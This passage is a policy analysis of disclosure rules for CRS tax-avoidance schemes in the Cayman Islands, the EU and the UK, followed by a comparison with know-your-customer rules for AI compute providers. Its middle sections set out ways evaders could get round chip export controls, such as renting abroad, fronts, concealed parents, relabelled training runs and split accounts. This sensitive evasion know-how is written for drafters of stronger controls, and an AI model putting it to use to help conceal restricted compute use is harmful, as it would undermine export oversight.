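The Cayman Islands took part in the 2022 signing and committed to rules based on the OECD's model. In January 2024 their government published its responses to a second round of consultation. Harneys' *Cayman Islands Introduces The Mandatory Disclosure Rules For CRS Avoidance Arrangements* (2024), published that March, lists aligning the regulations with the OECD's model as a next step, although its title suggests that the rules were already in place. It is unclear whether the government has since brought them into force.

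The financial regulator, a law firm and associations of fund managers and insurers responded to the consultation. They wanted to know who counts as an "intermediary" or a "client", and how to tell whether somebody has designed an arrangement to circumvent the CRS. As Harneys report, the government offered four signs:

- a transaction so highly structured that avoiding a CRS report is the logical explanation
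- a transaction that makes no commercial sense apart from avoiding a report
- owners who hold just under a reporting threshold, such as 24% where the limit is 25%
- a customer who refuses to explain a transaction or structure when asked

The ownership example needs care, because four siblings and a cousin might each own about a fifth of a family company for ordinary reasons. It is more convincing if one person used to own the whole company and gave 76% to relatives shortly before opening an account. The fourth sign is a useful addition to the OECD's hallmarks, which describe features of an arrangement rather than the customer's behaviour. If a customer refused to say why she holds her savings through three companies, a bank officer would have something definite to report. The refusal would still be only evidence, since some people dislike explaining their finances.

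The government also said that intermediaries need not tell clients when they send personal data to the tax authority. A client who doesn't know about a report can't rearrange her affairs in response before the authority reads it.

### The EU's category D and the British regulations

The United Kingdom applied DAC6 before 2023. When the Brexit transition period ended in December 2020, it cut its version back to category D, so British advisers no longer had to report the directive's other types of tax planning. The 2023 regulations then replaced category D with the OECD's definitions.

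DAC6 has five categories of hallmarks, A to E. For categories A and B and part of C, an adviser must report an arrangement only if a tax advantage is one of the main benefits a person could expect from it. This main benefit test does not apply to category D, so an adviser who helps to hide an account can't avoid reporting by arguing that the client mainly wanted privacy.

Category D has two hallmarks. D1 covers arrangements that may undermine the automatic exchange of account data or that take advantage of its absence. D2 covers ownership chains that make the real owner unidentifiable, run through entities without real business activity, and involve a country other than the owner's. The table compares both hallmarks with the British rules.

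| | EU, category D | United Kingdom since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| CRS avoidance | The arrangement may have the effect of undermining reporting, or exploits the lack of an exchange agreement | A reasonable person would conclude that its design, marketing or effect circumvents the CRS |
| Hidden owners | D2, with no express exemption for institutional investors | The OECD's test, with that exemption |
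| Look-back | To 25 June 2018 | To 25 June 2018 |
| Who reports older arrangements | Intermediaries or, failing them, taxpayers | Promoters |
| Penalties | Each country sets its own | Up to GBP 5,000 in ordinary cases, with higher and daily penalties available |

The words "may have the effect" make D1 broad. Suppose a French engineer's new employer pays him in a country that has no exchange agreement with France, so he moves his savings to a bank there. D1 expressly mentions such transfers. Under the British rules, his adviser would also ask whether the transfer undermines the policy of the CRS, and could reasonably decide that it does not.

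In other respects the British rules are broader. They cover schemes marketed as a way round the CRS even if they cannot work, whereas D1 has no general marketing test. D1 does include products that only "purport" to fall outside reporting, so it covers some schemes that don't work. DAC6 also lets governments use the OECD's rules and commentary to interpret category D, so the difference in practice may be smaller than the wording suggests.

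Both look-back periods begin on the day DAC6 came into force, more than three and a half years after the date in the OECD's model. So neither would cover Y's 2016 house purchase unless his adviser later did further work on the arrangement.

EU law requires penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" but sets no amounts. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Council Directive 2011/16/EU on administrative cooperation* (2025) found that penalties vary considerably between countries. The Commission had proposed minimum penalties for the EU's main reporting duties, but national governments rejected them in the Council. The fine an adviser faces in a particular EU country can therefore still be smaller than his fee, as it was for KPMG's tax shelter.

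### How a disclosure reaches another country

A disclosure to the adviser's own tax authority is of limited use if the client owes tax elsewhere. In 2019 the OECD therefore published the *International Exchange Framework for Mandatory Disclosure Rules on CRS Avoidance Arrangements*, which contains a standard data format and a multilateral agreement modelled on the one for CRS data. Tax authorities that sign the agreement can send each other disclosures once a year.

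The agreement had 15 signatories in 2022, and Norway signed in 2024, so there are at least 16. Sixteen signatories could form at most 120 exchange pairs, but the actual number may be much lower, because signing an agreement of this type does not by itself start exchanges with every other signatory. It is unclear how many pairs exchange information today.

HMRC shares disclosures with tax authorities that apply equivalent rules. The law firm Wiggin confirms that the United Kingdom was among the first signatories of the agreement to exchange them. If a London adviser reports a scheme sold to one client in Norway and another in Singapore, HMRC can send details of the client in Norway to that country's tax authority once the two countries have activated their exchange link. If Singapore has no equivalent rules, its tax authority will not learn of the other client in this way, although HMRC might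 still tell it under an ordinary tax treaty.

This gives a country with a tax base to protect a good reason to adopt the rules, because it would start to receive reports on its own residents. A country like the United Arab Emirates has much less reason to adopt them, because it has no personal income tax and may earn money from the advisers who would have to report.

EU tax authorities must put disclosures into a central directory, which all 27 member states can read, within a month of the end of each quarter. A scheme that an adviser reports in January should therefore be visible across the EU by the end of April. Under the OECD's annual exchange, the same report could take a year or more to reach a foreign authority, and by then the promoter may have sold the scheme to many more people. The United Kingdom lost access to the directory when it left the EU.

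### What advisers have reported

DAC6 has produced a large number of reports, but few of them concern category D. According to the European Commission's *Council Directive on administrative cooperation in the field of taxation (recast)* (2026), a legislative proposal with an impact assessment, EU countries have put 79,274 reports on more than 60,000 arrangements into the directory since 2020. The shares by category are:

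| Category | What it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A | General features, such as confidentiality clauses and standardised documents | 35% |
| B | Specific tax planning techniques | 34% |
| C | Cross-border transactions | 16% |
| D | CRS avoidance and hidden owners | 4% |
| E | Prices charged between related companies | 12% |

Category D's 4% is probably a share of all the hallmarks listed, because one report can list several hallmarks and the shares add up to about 100%. So 4% of the 79,274 reports, or about 3,200, is probably not the number that concerned category D. The impact assessment's exact counts for category A add up to 53,745 between July 2020 and December 2025. If these are 35% of all the hallmarks listed, advisers and taxpayers listed category D hallmarks about 6,000 times, or roughly 40 times a year for each EU country. This estimate is rough because the shares come from an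 evaluation that covers the years to 2023.

The 4% also counts CRS avoidance and hidden ownership together, so it does not show how many CRS avoidance schemes advisers have disclosed. The Commission has separate counts for each hallmark in category A and presumably for D1 and D2 too.

Reporting is also very uneven. Four countries account for 75% of all reports, and the other 23 average about 160 a year each. Large economies would produce more reports anyway, but governments also interpret the directive differently. The European Court of Auditors found in 2024 that countries apply DAC6 inconsistently. According to KPMG's *European Commission publishes report on the evaluation of the DAC*, the auditors also criticised the low number and quality of reports and the low penalties. Businesses, however, complain that they have to report too much. Both complaints can be fair if advisers in a few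 countries report almost everything and advisers elsewhere report very little.

Many category A reports are precautionary. Tax authorities told the Commission that advisers often file just because of an ordinary confidentiality clause, even if it has nothing to do with tax. Officials then have to look for serious schemes among thousands of harmless ones.

### What tax authorities did with the reports

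It is hard to find out how many audits these reports led to, or what tax authorities collected in penalties. The European Commission found that member states do not effectively monitor or publish what they achieve with the data. It is also hard to tell which source led to the extra tax, because auditors usually combine a disclosure with bank data and domestic records.

The evaluation estimates that the EU's system of tax data exchange brings in about EUR 6.8 billion a year. Exchanges of data on accounts and several kinds of income supply EUR 1.2 billion of this, and country-by-country reports from multinational companies supply the other EUR 5.6 billion. The official estimate therefore attributes nothing to DAC6 and offers no financial evidence that disclosure works. DAC6 reports may still be useful, because a government that reads about a loophole and closes it may never see a figure for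 the tax it saved.

The reports are also difficult to use. In 2025 tax authorities could automatically match 56.8% of taxpayer numbers in DAC6 data to a person or company in their own records, compared with 67.9% for financial account data. Schemes are described in free text, which computers cannot easily sort, and the reporting format does not require advisers to identify the non-EU countries involved. This is a serious omission for CRS avoidance, because the key fact is often where the money went. An official looking for every scheme that uses residence papers from Vanuatu might have to read the descriptions one by one.

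### Deterrence or silence

A low count of category D reports could mean that the rules work well or that they barely work. Suppose advisers in one country would sell 100 CRS avoidance schemes a year if they didn't have to disclose them. If the duty to disclose prevents 80 of those sales and advisers report the other 20, the tax authority receives 20 reports. If the duty prevents no sales and advisers report only one scheme in five, the tax authority also receives 20 reports, but clients are using another 80 schemes that it doesn't know about.

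There is some reason to think the rules deter advisers from selling avoidance schemes. A respectable bank or law firm has little to gain from selling a scheme if it must report the details and the client's name to the tax authority. But disclosure records can't distinguish an adviser who stopped selling a scheme for this reason from one who kept selling it without reporting it, since neither appears in them.

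The low share is more surprising because category D has no main benefit test, which should make it easier to trigger than most of category A. Advisers who report a harmless confidentiality clause to be safe might also be expected to report a doubtful offshore company. One explanation is that the two groups of reports come from different people. Large firms with compliance departments file many of the precautionary reports about ordinary business deals, while clients who hide accounts probably use smaller advisers, some of them outside the EU. Another is that far fewer people set up CRS avoidance schemes than take part in ordinary cross-border deals.

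Taxpayers file about a third of all DAC6 reports themselves, probably usually because a company designed the arrangement in-house or its lawyer claimed professional secrecy. The share is probably lower for CRS avoidance, because a client who filed a report would often be exposing his own avoidance.

A tax authority could check how many of the CRS avoidance schemes it found through audits, leaks and informants had also been disclosed. This would help it judge whether a low number of reports meant that the rules had deterred schemes or that people were failing to report them. Two disclosures among 50 such schemes would suggest widespread failure to report, while 40 would make the low number more reassuring. The result would be inexact because investigators tend to find the clumsier schemes, but it would be more informative than a count of reports.

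### The Court of Justice on lawyers' secrecy

DAC6 lets EU countries excuse lawyers from reporting where this would breach professional secrecy. The directive originally required an excused lawyer to tell the other intermediaries, such as the client's bank or accountant, that they had to report. The Flemish bar association and others objected that this notice itself revealed who the lawyer was and that the client had consulted him.

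On 8 December 2022 the EU Court of Justice held in *Orde van Vlaamse Balies* (C-694/20) that lawyers' duty to notify other intermediaries violated the right to confidential communication with a lawyer. The court found the breach unnecessary because the other intermediaries already had their own duty to report and could not rely on the lawyer to remind them. A lawyer must still tell his own client about the client's duty to report.

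The judgment brought the EU closer to the OECD's model, which has only ever required a lawyer to notify the client. Tax authorities probably lose few reports where a bank or accountant knows enough about the scheme to recognise it. They lose more where only the lawyer sees the whole plan. If a lawyer sets up a trust for a client and the bank sees only an ordinary trust account, the bank no longer receives a notice that might have made it examine the account more closely, and the tax authority depends on the client to report the scheme.

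In the second case, *Belgian Association of Tax Lawyers* (C-623/22), the claimants challenged the directive more broadly, arguing that it was too vague, covered too many taxes and intruded too far into private life. The Court upheld it on 29 July 2024. It found terms such as "arrangement" and "intermediary" clear enough for advisers to work out what they had to report.

The Court also limited its earlier judgment to lawyers, who need to notify only their clients when they are excused from reporting a scheme. Some countries allow tax advisers or accountants to represent clients in court and give their professional secrecy much the same protection as lawyers'. These advisers may still be excused from reporting, but they must notify the other intermediaries, such as a bank, as well as the client.

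### The reform proposed in 2026

On 24 June 2026 the Commission proposed to merge the directive behind DAC6 and its amendments into a single text and to reduce what businesses must report. The proposal would delete DAC6's category A and exempt multinational groups that are subject to the 15% global minimum tax, unless the group receives benefits that could bring its tax below that rate. Category A appears in about 9,000 of the roughly 14,400 reports filed each year. Deleting it would remove few reports on CRS avoidance and make the rest easier to find. The exemption should also have little effect, since the large groups file only about 8% of reports and hidden accounts mostly belong to individuals.

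The Commission's case for the changes rests largely on cost, but its figures are difficult to reconcile. The 2025 evaluation put the cost to businesses of the whole system at EUR 604 million a year and attributed EUR 550 million of this to reporting financial accounts, which leaves EUR 54 million for everything else. Seven months later, the Commission estimated that the DAC6 changes alone would save businesses EUR 341 million a year. It cites the external study behind the evaluation for most of this saving, but the two official totals cannot both be right unless they count different things.

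The proposed reporting timetable could do more harm to efforts against CRS avoidance. Intermediaries would have 90 days to report instead of 30, and the period would begin only when somebody takes the first binding step to carry out an arrangement. Suppose that on 1 March a consultancy in Brussels offers clients a finished scheme for hiding accounts, and the first client signs the contracts on 1 September. Under the present rules, the consultancy must report by 31 March. Under the proposal, it would have until 30 November, and if no client signed, it would not have to report at all.

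The longer deadline should make the reports more complete, which is the Commission's reason for it. But the tax authority in Brussels would lose eight months in which it could warn banks. The EU's rules would also move further from the OECD's model, under which a promoter must report once the scheme is available to clients.

Other parts of the proposal would help. It confirms that a report must say when a non-EU country is involved. EU countries would have to report on what their cooperation achieves, and the Commission could publish anonymised summaries. Tax authorities would also exchange information on the real owners of property. This could expose the businesswoman who owns a villa through a nominee, even if her lawyer discloses nothing, as long as the villa is in the EU and the property register names her.

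The proposal also calls for the Council to define what counts as real business activity under D2, since advisers in different countries currently apply different standards. The Council would have five years to do this, according to the Luxembourg tax firm ATOZ (2026). D2 would stay in force in the meantime, so advisers could still be working without a common definition in the early 2030s.

Ireland, which chairs the Council's meetings in the second half of 2026, wants an agreement by the end of the year. By the time of Matheson's *Recasting DAC* (2026), it had held two of nine planned meetings, and governments already disagreed about how to simplify the rules. Matheson's *The DAC Recast* (2026) calls the target ambitious. An EU tax law needs the agreement of all 27 governments. If they agree, countries would have until 31 December 2027 to pass national laws, according to Arthur Cox's *The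 Recast Directive on Administrative Cooperation*, and the new rules would apply from 1 January 2028.

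## How evaders could misstate who uses computing power

Some researchers and governments want companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers, much as banks do under the CRS. Training a large AI model means running calculations over huge amounts of data, which can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. Many developers rent these chips from a cloud provider and use them over the internet, so the staff who run the training, the company they work for and the chips can be in three different countries.

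A compute reporting regime would require the provider to report who a large customer is, who ultimately controls it, what country it belongs to and how much computation it used. These correspond to the account holder, the controlling person, the country of tax residence and the balance in a CRS report. Computation is usually measured in operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A US executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model.

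*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud providers log all use under a unique identity for each user, report suspicious activity, and refuse large amounts of computing power to anyone they have not verified. Regulators would inspect the logs, and countries that had agreed not to train models above a certain size could use such reports to check on one another. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes a similar scheme for the United States alone, so that the government could identify high-risk customers and have providers turn them away. It accepts that the scheme would miss some models that malicious people develop or use, because a threshold low enough to catch every model would produce more data than officials could use.

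Under the CRS, a false answer sends the data to the wrong country. A government that wants to keep its chips away from a rival's military collects the data for itself, so a false answer causes the government to miss a customer it should have stopped. Misdirected reports would be a problem mainly under a treaty that sent each report to the user's home country.

### Duties in force, proposed and lapsed

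The 2023 executive order was an early attempt to impose such duties. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) explains that the order required American providers to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign person used their services to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, published the proposed rule to carry this out, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on 29 January 2024. The rule would have required cloud providers and foreign resellers of their services to verify the identity of foreign customers. According to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2024), the customer data they would have collected included a company's owners, with a 25% ownership threshold.

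The Bureau does not appear to have adopted the proposal. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, lists no developments after the consultation closed on 29 April 2024. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, describes the proposal as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Neither source records a withdrawal.

President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the reports on foreign training runs. The identity checks are based on a January 2021 order, and *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (Federal Register, 2026) keeps the national emergency behind that order in force. The Commerce Department could therefore probably still revive the identity-check half of the proposal.

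In November 2026 the government took a different approach. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a lot of computing power to "restricted companies", meaning those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip capacity. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips at full power.

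This licensing rule produces some of the information that a compute reporting regime would collect. Suppliers must obtain records of how a data centre checks its customers and their owners. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), companies that ship chips without a licence to US-owned businesses in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil must also file monthly reports. These name the parties, their ultimate parents and any further users, and give the number and capacity of the chips, but they do not show how much computation each data centre customer has used.

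| Measure | What it requires or allows | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Providers report foreigners who train frontier models | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US proposal, January 2024 | Providers identify foreign customers and their owners | Apparently never adopted |
| Remote Access Security Act | The Commerce Department may regulate remote use of controlled chips | Passed by the House, not by the Senate |
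| Chip Security Act | Chipmakers track their chips and report suspected diversion | Before Congress |
| US remote access rule | Licences and customer checks for data centres that serve restricted companies | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Malaysian disclosure duty | Data centres disclose chip imports and power use | Announced in November 2026 |

Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill 369 to 22. The sponsors will have to reintroduce it if the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in January 2027.

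### Renting from a provider outside the rules

The best-documented method is renting chips abroad, which resembles opening an account at a bank that does not report. By the mid-2020s, US export controls prevented Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but they could apparently still rent time on them in other countries, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

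The most detailed case involves INF Tech, a startup in Shanghai. The Polish technology site Telepolis, relying on the Wall Street Journal, reports in *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* that the company gained access to about 2,300 banned Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia. The deal was reportedly worth up to USD 100 million, and the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese client. Telepolis also mentions allegations that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their Qwen and Doubao models in rented data centres in Southeast Asia. The US government has alleged that another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, used Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

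None of these accounts reports a court finding, and whether renting the chips was unlawful is disputed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the Bureau's earlier advice that the "service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to" its export rules. The Bureau now maintains that an October 2023 rule on chips exported "for an entity" based in China has always applied to some rentals. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that, on this reading, the rule covers a Chinese company that was the real purchaser of the chips or that used more than half of a data centre's capacity. The rule might therefore cover INF Tech's deal, because the operator bought the chips with that client in mind.

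Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the Bureau's statements about earlier deals contestable. The Bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate such rentals, and that makes it harder to argue that the rentals were already illegal. Journalists have reported the INF Tech deal in some detail. It looked lawful under the official advice of the time, but the Bureau's new reading may make it a violation.

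The INF Tech case is also a poor example of misstatement, since the Indonesian operator knew who its client was. INF Tech is closer to a tax evader who banks in the United States, outside the CRS, than to X with his certificate. The operator could have reported its client accurately, but the accounts of the case mention no rule requiring it to report.

Sales figures offer indirect evidence of a shift, as deposit figures do for countries that sell passports. According to a JPMorgan report cited by NDTV Profit, the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to customers with Singapore addresses rose from 8% to 22% in the years after the US controls took effect. But a billing address does not show where the chips went or who used them, and multinational companies have ordinary reasons to buy through Singapore. Nvidia stopped publishing the figure in July 2025.

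The November rule makes this move harder in a way that the CRS cannot, because the obligation applies wherever the chips are. A data centre cannot escape it by being in Indonesia. To avoid the rule, a provider would have to use chips that the United States does not control, and according to Telepolis, even the best from the Chinese firms Huawei and Cambricon are slower and use more power than Western ones. Data centres that already serve restricted companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

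### A subsidiary in a permissive country

Instead of buying residence, a company can set up a subsidiary in a country that faces no restrictions and have the subsidiary sign the contract for computing power. This usually costs far less than a Caribbean passport. If the regime recorded only where a customer is incorporated, the provider's report would be correct but useless, like the bank's report on X.

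The November rule classifies a company by its headquarters and ultimate parent rather than by where it is incorporated. A Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company therefore counts as a restricted company. To hide this, it would have to leave the parent off the ownership records it shows the data centre. That would be a false statement, like X leaving his home country off the bank's form.

A company might also really move. If its managers and engineers leave Shanghai for Singapore and its Chinese parent sells its shares, the company is like the woman who emigrates and then truthfully names her new country. Cases are harder to judge when only part of the company moves, for example when the head office leaves but most of the engineers stay. Tax authorities have long had to decide whether somebody has really left, and officials who control chips would need to develop a similar test.

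The reports on INF Tech, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot AI do not describe a subsidiary that concealed its parent from a data centre, so this parallel is a conjecture. It is plausible because companies can easily create subsidiaries, and the drafters of the rule evidently expected such concealment.

### Resellers and front customers

An evader could use a reseller or front company, much like a nominee shareholder, to rent chips in its own name and pass on the access. The provider would then know only the intermediary, not the customer behind it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and data centres may now need information about that customer, and that their existing contracts may not entitle them to it.

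Many firms resell cloud services openly, and a reseller that keeps its client list private is not hiding anything from the authorities if it would answer when asked. It becomes a nominee when it presents itself as the user. The provider may be unable to tell a reseller from a nominee until somebody asks who uses the service.

A front customer might train models for a restricted company without giving it access to the computing power. Nobody from the restricted company would log in, so the provider's records would show only the front customer's staff. This arrangement resembles the OECD's example of hidden control through an option to buy. According to Holland & Knight, the rule's preamble covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them or supplies them to it.

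The 25% test in the 2024 proposal would have left another loophole. If five people each held 20% of a company, none of them would reach the limit, and the provider would have to find out by other means whether one of them controlled the rest. The Cayman government treats holdings just under a limit as a warning sign, which would be useful here too.

The accounts of the four companies do not describe a front customer deceiving a data centre either. The Indonesian operator openly acted as an intermediary between the chip seller and INF Tech. The use of fronts to rent computing power therefore also remains a conjecture.

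### A training run described as something else

A customer could also describe a training run as an exempt use, much as a promoter sells a bank account as a "pension". Exemptions for computing power depend on what the customer is calculating, which is harder to check than the terms of a pension.

The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. To qualify, a system has to be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and anyone who relies on the exemption must file a report with the Bureau. A customer who claimed the exemption but trained a language model would be making a false statement. If the customer started with a recommender and later switched to a language model, the original statement would have been true, but the new use would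 need a licence once it exceeded the limit.

Some companies could validly claim the exemption for one project but not another. ByteDance, for example, recommends videos on TikTok and also develops the Doubao language models (this does not suggest that it would mislabel anything). So a data centre operator could not tell from a customer's line of business whether a project is exempt. The operator can see how many chips the customer is using and for how long, but usually has no right to examine the data or the code.

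A regime that covers only training has a similar weakness. Running a finished model for many users also keeps thousands of chips busy, so a customer could describe training as that instead. The pattern of use may help distinguish them, because demand from users tends to rise and fall over the day while a training run continues steadily. An official could ask why the pattern doesn't match the customer's description but could not treat the mismatch as proof.

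The exemption for recommenders was only a few weeks old in early December 2026, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence of how people will use it. For now, the relabelled training run is the most speculative of the four parallels.

### Three accounts below the threshold

Suppose a provider has to report any customer that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A company needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and divides the work among three accounts that each use 4 × 10²⁵. Each account reaches only 40% of the threshold, although the total is 20% above it.

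| Where the accounts are | What a provider can see | Who reports |
|---|---|---|
| One provider, all in the company's name | One customer with 1.2 × 10²⁶ | The provider |
| One provider, in the names of three subsidiaries with a known parent | Three customers with 4 × 10²⁵ each and the same parent | The provider, if the rule adds them together |
| One provider, in the names of three front companies | Three customers with 4 × 10²⁵ each and no apparent connection | Nobody |
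| Three providers, all in the company's own name | Each sees one customer with 4 × 10²⁵ | Nobody |

The company does not have to lie in the last case. Each provider has the right name, owner and amount, and is correct not to report. Only the company's own records show the total of 1.2 × 10²⁶, so an inspector who visited one provider would find nothing wrong. Y's bank, by contrast, held a misleading record because he gave a false address.

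The company with USD 600,000 in three banks used the same method under the CRS, but it could divide its money with almost no difficulty. A training run is a single job, so dividing it causes delays, engineers have to combine the results, and more people learn of the plan. Many honest customers also use several providers because of price or a shortage of chips, so having three accounts is not suspicious in itself.

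Even a third of such a run is large. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used in training. If the chips run at 40% of that speed for 100 days, each account needs about 11,600 chips and the whole run about 34,700. A provider would certainly notice a customer of that size, even if it had no duty to report the customer.

The November rule would treat these accounts differently because it measures the capacity a customer can use at one time. If the company had a Chinese parent, each account's capacity would be about 15 times the limit of roughly 750 H100s. To stay below the limit at every provider, the company would have to split the run among at least 47 providers, or 16 if the run could take 300 days. A low limit on capacity therefore makes splitting much harder than a high threshold for total operations.

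The rule also adds together the capacity of "linked data centres", separate sites whose networks let them work as a single pool. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to assess whether theirs count as linked. The definition seems to fit one operator with three connected buildings better than three competitors that share a customer. If the competitors' networks are not connected, the rule probably does not add their capacity together, even when the customer uses all of it for the same model.

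### Where the comparison is weaker

Banks report millions of accounts under the CRS, many of them in the names of individuals. Far fewer customers could train a frontier model, and nearly all of them are companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* predicts that a regime limited to frontier AI would affect only a small number of AI firms and providers. Officials could therefore examine each large customer individually, which bank supervisors could not do for every account. A person can hide a savings account for decades, but a company that releases a powerful model is likely to face questions about which chips it used, and it has employees who know the answer.

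Data centres are also much easier to find than money. At 700 watts each, the 34,700 chips in the example would draw about 24 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. Inspectors can visit the building and count the chips. Malaysia's planned disclosures would show where large numbers of chips are. Nvidia will require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its chip location-tracking technology, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

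These physical checks work best against a provider that tries to stay outside the regime. They are much less useful against a front customer, because an inspector can find every chip in the right rack in Jakarta and still not know who is using them from another country. To find out, she needs the provider's customer records, which may contain the same false answers that a bank would have on file.

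Timing helps these evaders more than it helps people who evade the CRS. A tax authority can still collect the tax after a late report, but a government that wants to stop a training run needs to learn of it before the run ends, because the developer can then copy the model file and move it. A bank customer who misstates her residence has to maintain the false claim for as long as the account is open, while a front company that rents chips for the run in the example has to conceal the real user for only 100 days.

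## Writing checks and disclosure duties for computing power

Anyone drafting a compute reporting regime can start from two published proposals. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim suggested in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that providers identify every customer above a threshold of computation, along with the customer's owners and managers. A year later, *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and seven colleagues, explained how providers could measure a customer's use from records they already keep. A bill drafted in the US Congress in 2026 would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Neither paper reports results from a working regime, so drafters have to rely on evidence from tax and banking.

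### What fixes a customer's country

Suppose an AI company called Ferrant has its parent company in Country A. Its subsidiary in Country B signs a contract for servers in Country C. Of the 40 engineers who direct the training, 30 work in A and 10 in B.

| What fixes the country | Ferrant's country | How Ferrant could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where the customer is incorporated | B | Register a subsidiary somewhere else |
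| Where the ultimate parent has its seat | A | Sell the subsidiary, or put a nominee in front of the parent |
| Where the people directing the work are | A and B | Move the engineers, or disguise where they log in |
| All three | A and B | All of the above |

The drafter should use all three ties and have the provider report every country they point to. Incorporation alone is too easy to change. The parent's seat is better, but it fails if Ferrant sells the subsidiary to an investor in B and the 30 engineers stay in A, because only the third tie then points to A. Country C should not count as Ferrant's country, because its authority receives the provider's reports, just as the authority in a bank's country receives the bank's reports.

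The CRS is good support for the principle behind this choice, since it requires a customer to name every tax residence, and the 2023 amendments stopped people from using a treaty tiebreaker to name only one. It does not yet show how well the principle works, because the first exchanges under the amended rules are due in 2027.

The drafter also has to define "owner" for the second tie. Egan and Heim borrow the US Treasury's definition, which covers anyone who holds at least 25% of a company or exercises substantial control over it. The control test catches owners who keep their shares below 25%.

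*Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that American providers could ease privacy disputes with allies by reporting to the government of the allied country where a customer is domiciled. If "domiciled" means incorporated, Ferrant's report would go to B and nobody in A would see it. The CRS fails in the same way when X shows his certificate. The authority in C should therefore keep a copy of each report and send it to every country with a tie to the customer.

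Reporting every tie has a drawback that tax reporting mostly does not. An honest company with a small laboratory in A might not want A's government to know how much computing power it uses, especially if A has a rival AI industry. The drafter could limit what A receives to the company's name, owners and total use, and leave out the project.

### When a provider must doubt the customer's statement

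The customer states its ties on a form, and the provider needs a rule for when it must reject the form. The CRS "reason to know" test is easy to adapt. Under it, a provider could not rely on a statement that a prudent provider with the same records would question. Those records would include whatever its sales staff and contractors know.

US export rules already contain a similar standard. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that a "red flag" in a transaction obliges an exporter to make inquiries, and that the exporter cannot escape this duty by avoiding the information. The test is thus familiar in both tax and export law, but evidence of its effect is much weaker, because tax supervisors have published little about how many false forms it stops.

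The drafter also has to decide when the provider must start its checks. Egan and Heim would have providers set alerts when a customer's use reaches, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off anyone who reaches the threshold without passing the checks. But a company that splits a run across three accounts, each at 40% of the threshold, would never set off an alert. Starting the checks when the customer places its order would be safer. A customer who wants thousands of chips usually has to negotiate with the provider in advance, as Egan and Heim point out, so there is time for the checks.

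The provider should finish the checks before it gives the customer access. In exceptional cases, banks can have up to 90 days to obtain a missing form, but the same allowance for a computing provider would cover most of a 100-day training run.

A customer from a listed jurisdiction would have to answer four questions.

| Question | Independent evidence |
|---|---|
| Who owns or controls your company, up to the last person or parent, and what has changed in the past two years? | Company registers, the parent's published accounts, the owners named in the records of the customer's bank |
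| Who will direct this work, and in which countries will they be? | The provider's access logs, payroll records, office leases |
| Who will pay, and where does the money come from? | Name and country on the paying account, audited accounts, loan agreements |
| Who else will use the computing power or the finished model, and which other providers are you using for the project? | Resale and development contracts, records of data sent to other sites, reports from other providers |

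Unlike the OECD's yes-or-no question about 90 days in another country, these questions require names, places and dates, which the provider can compare with its own records.

According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, customers can falsify much of the personal information that providers collect, including names, billing addresses and IP addresses (which indicate where somebody connects from). They would find it very hard to alter the record of which chips they rented and for how long. Providers can therefore be far more certain of how much a customer used than of who the customer was, so evidence of identity should come from a third party, such as a bank or a company register, wherever possible.

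Inspectors can be misled even when they visit a site. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, accused of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. In the alleged scheme, inspectors were to see non-working replicas of servers with serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

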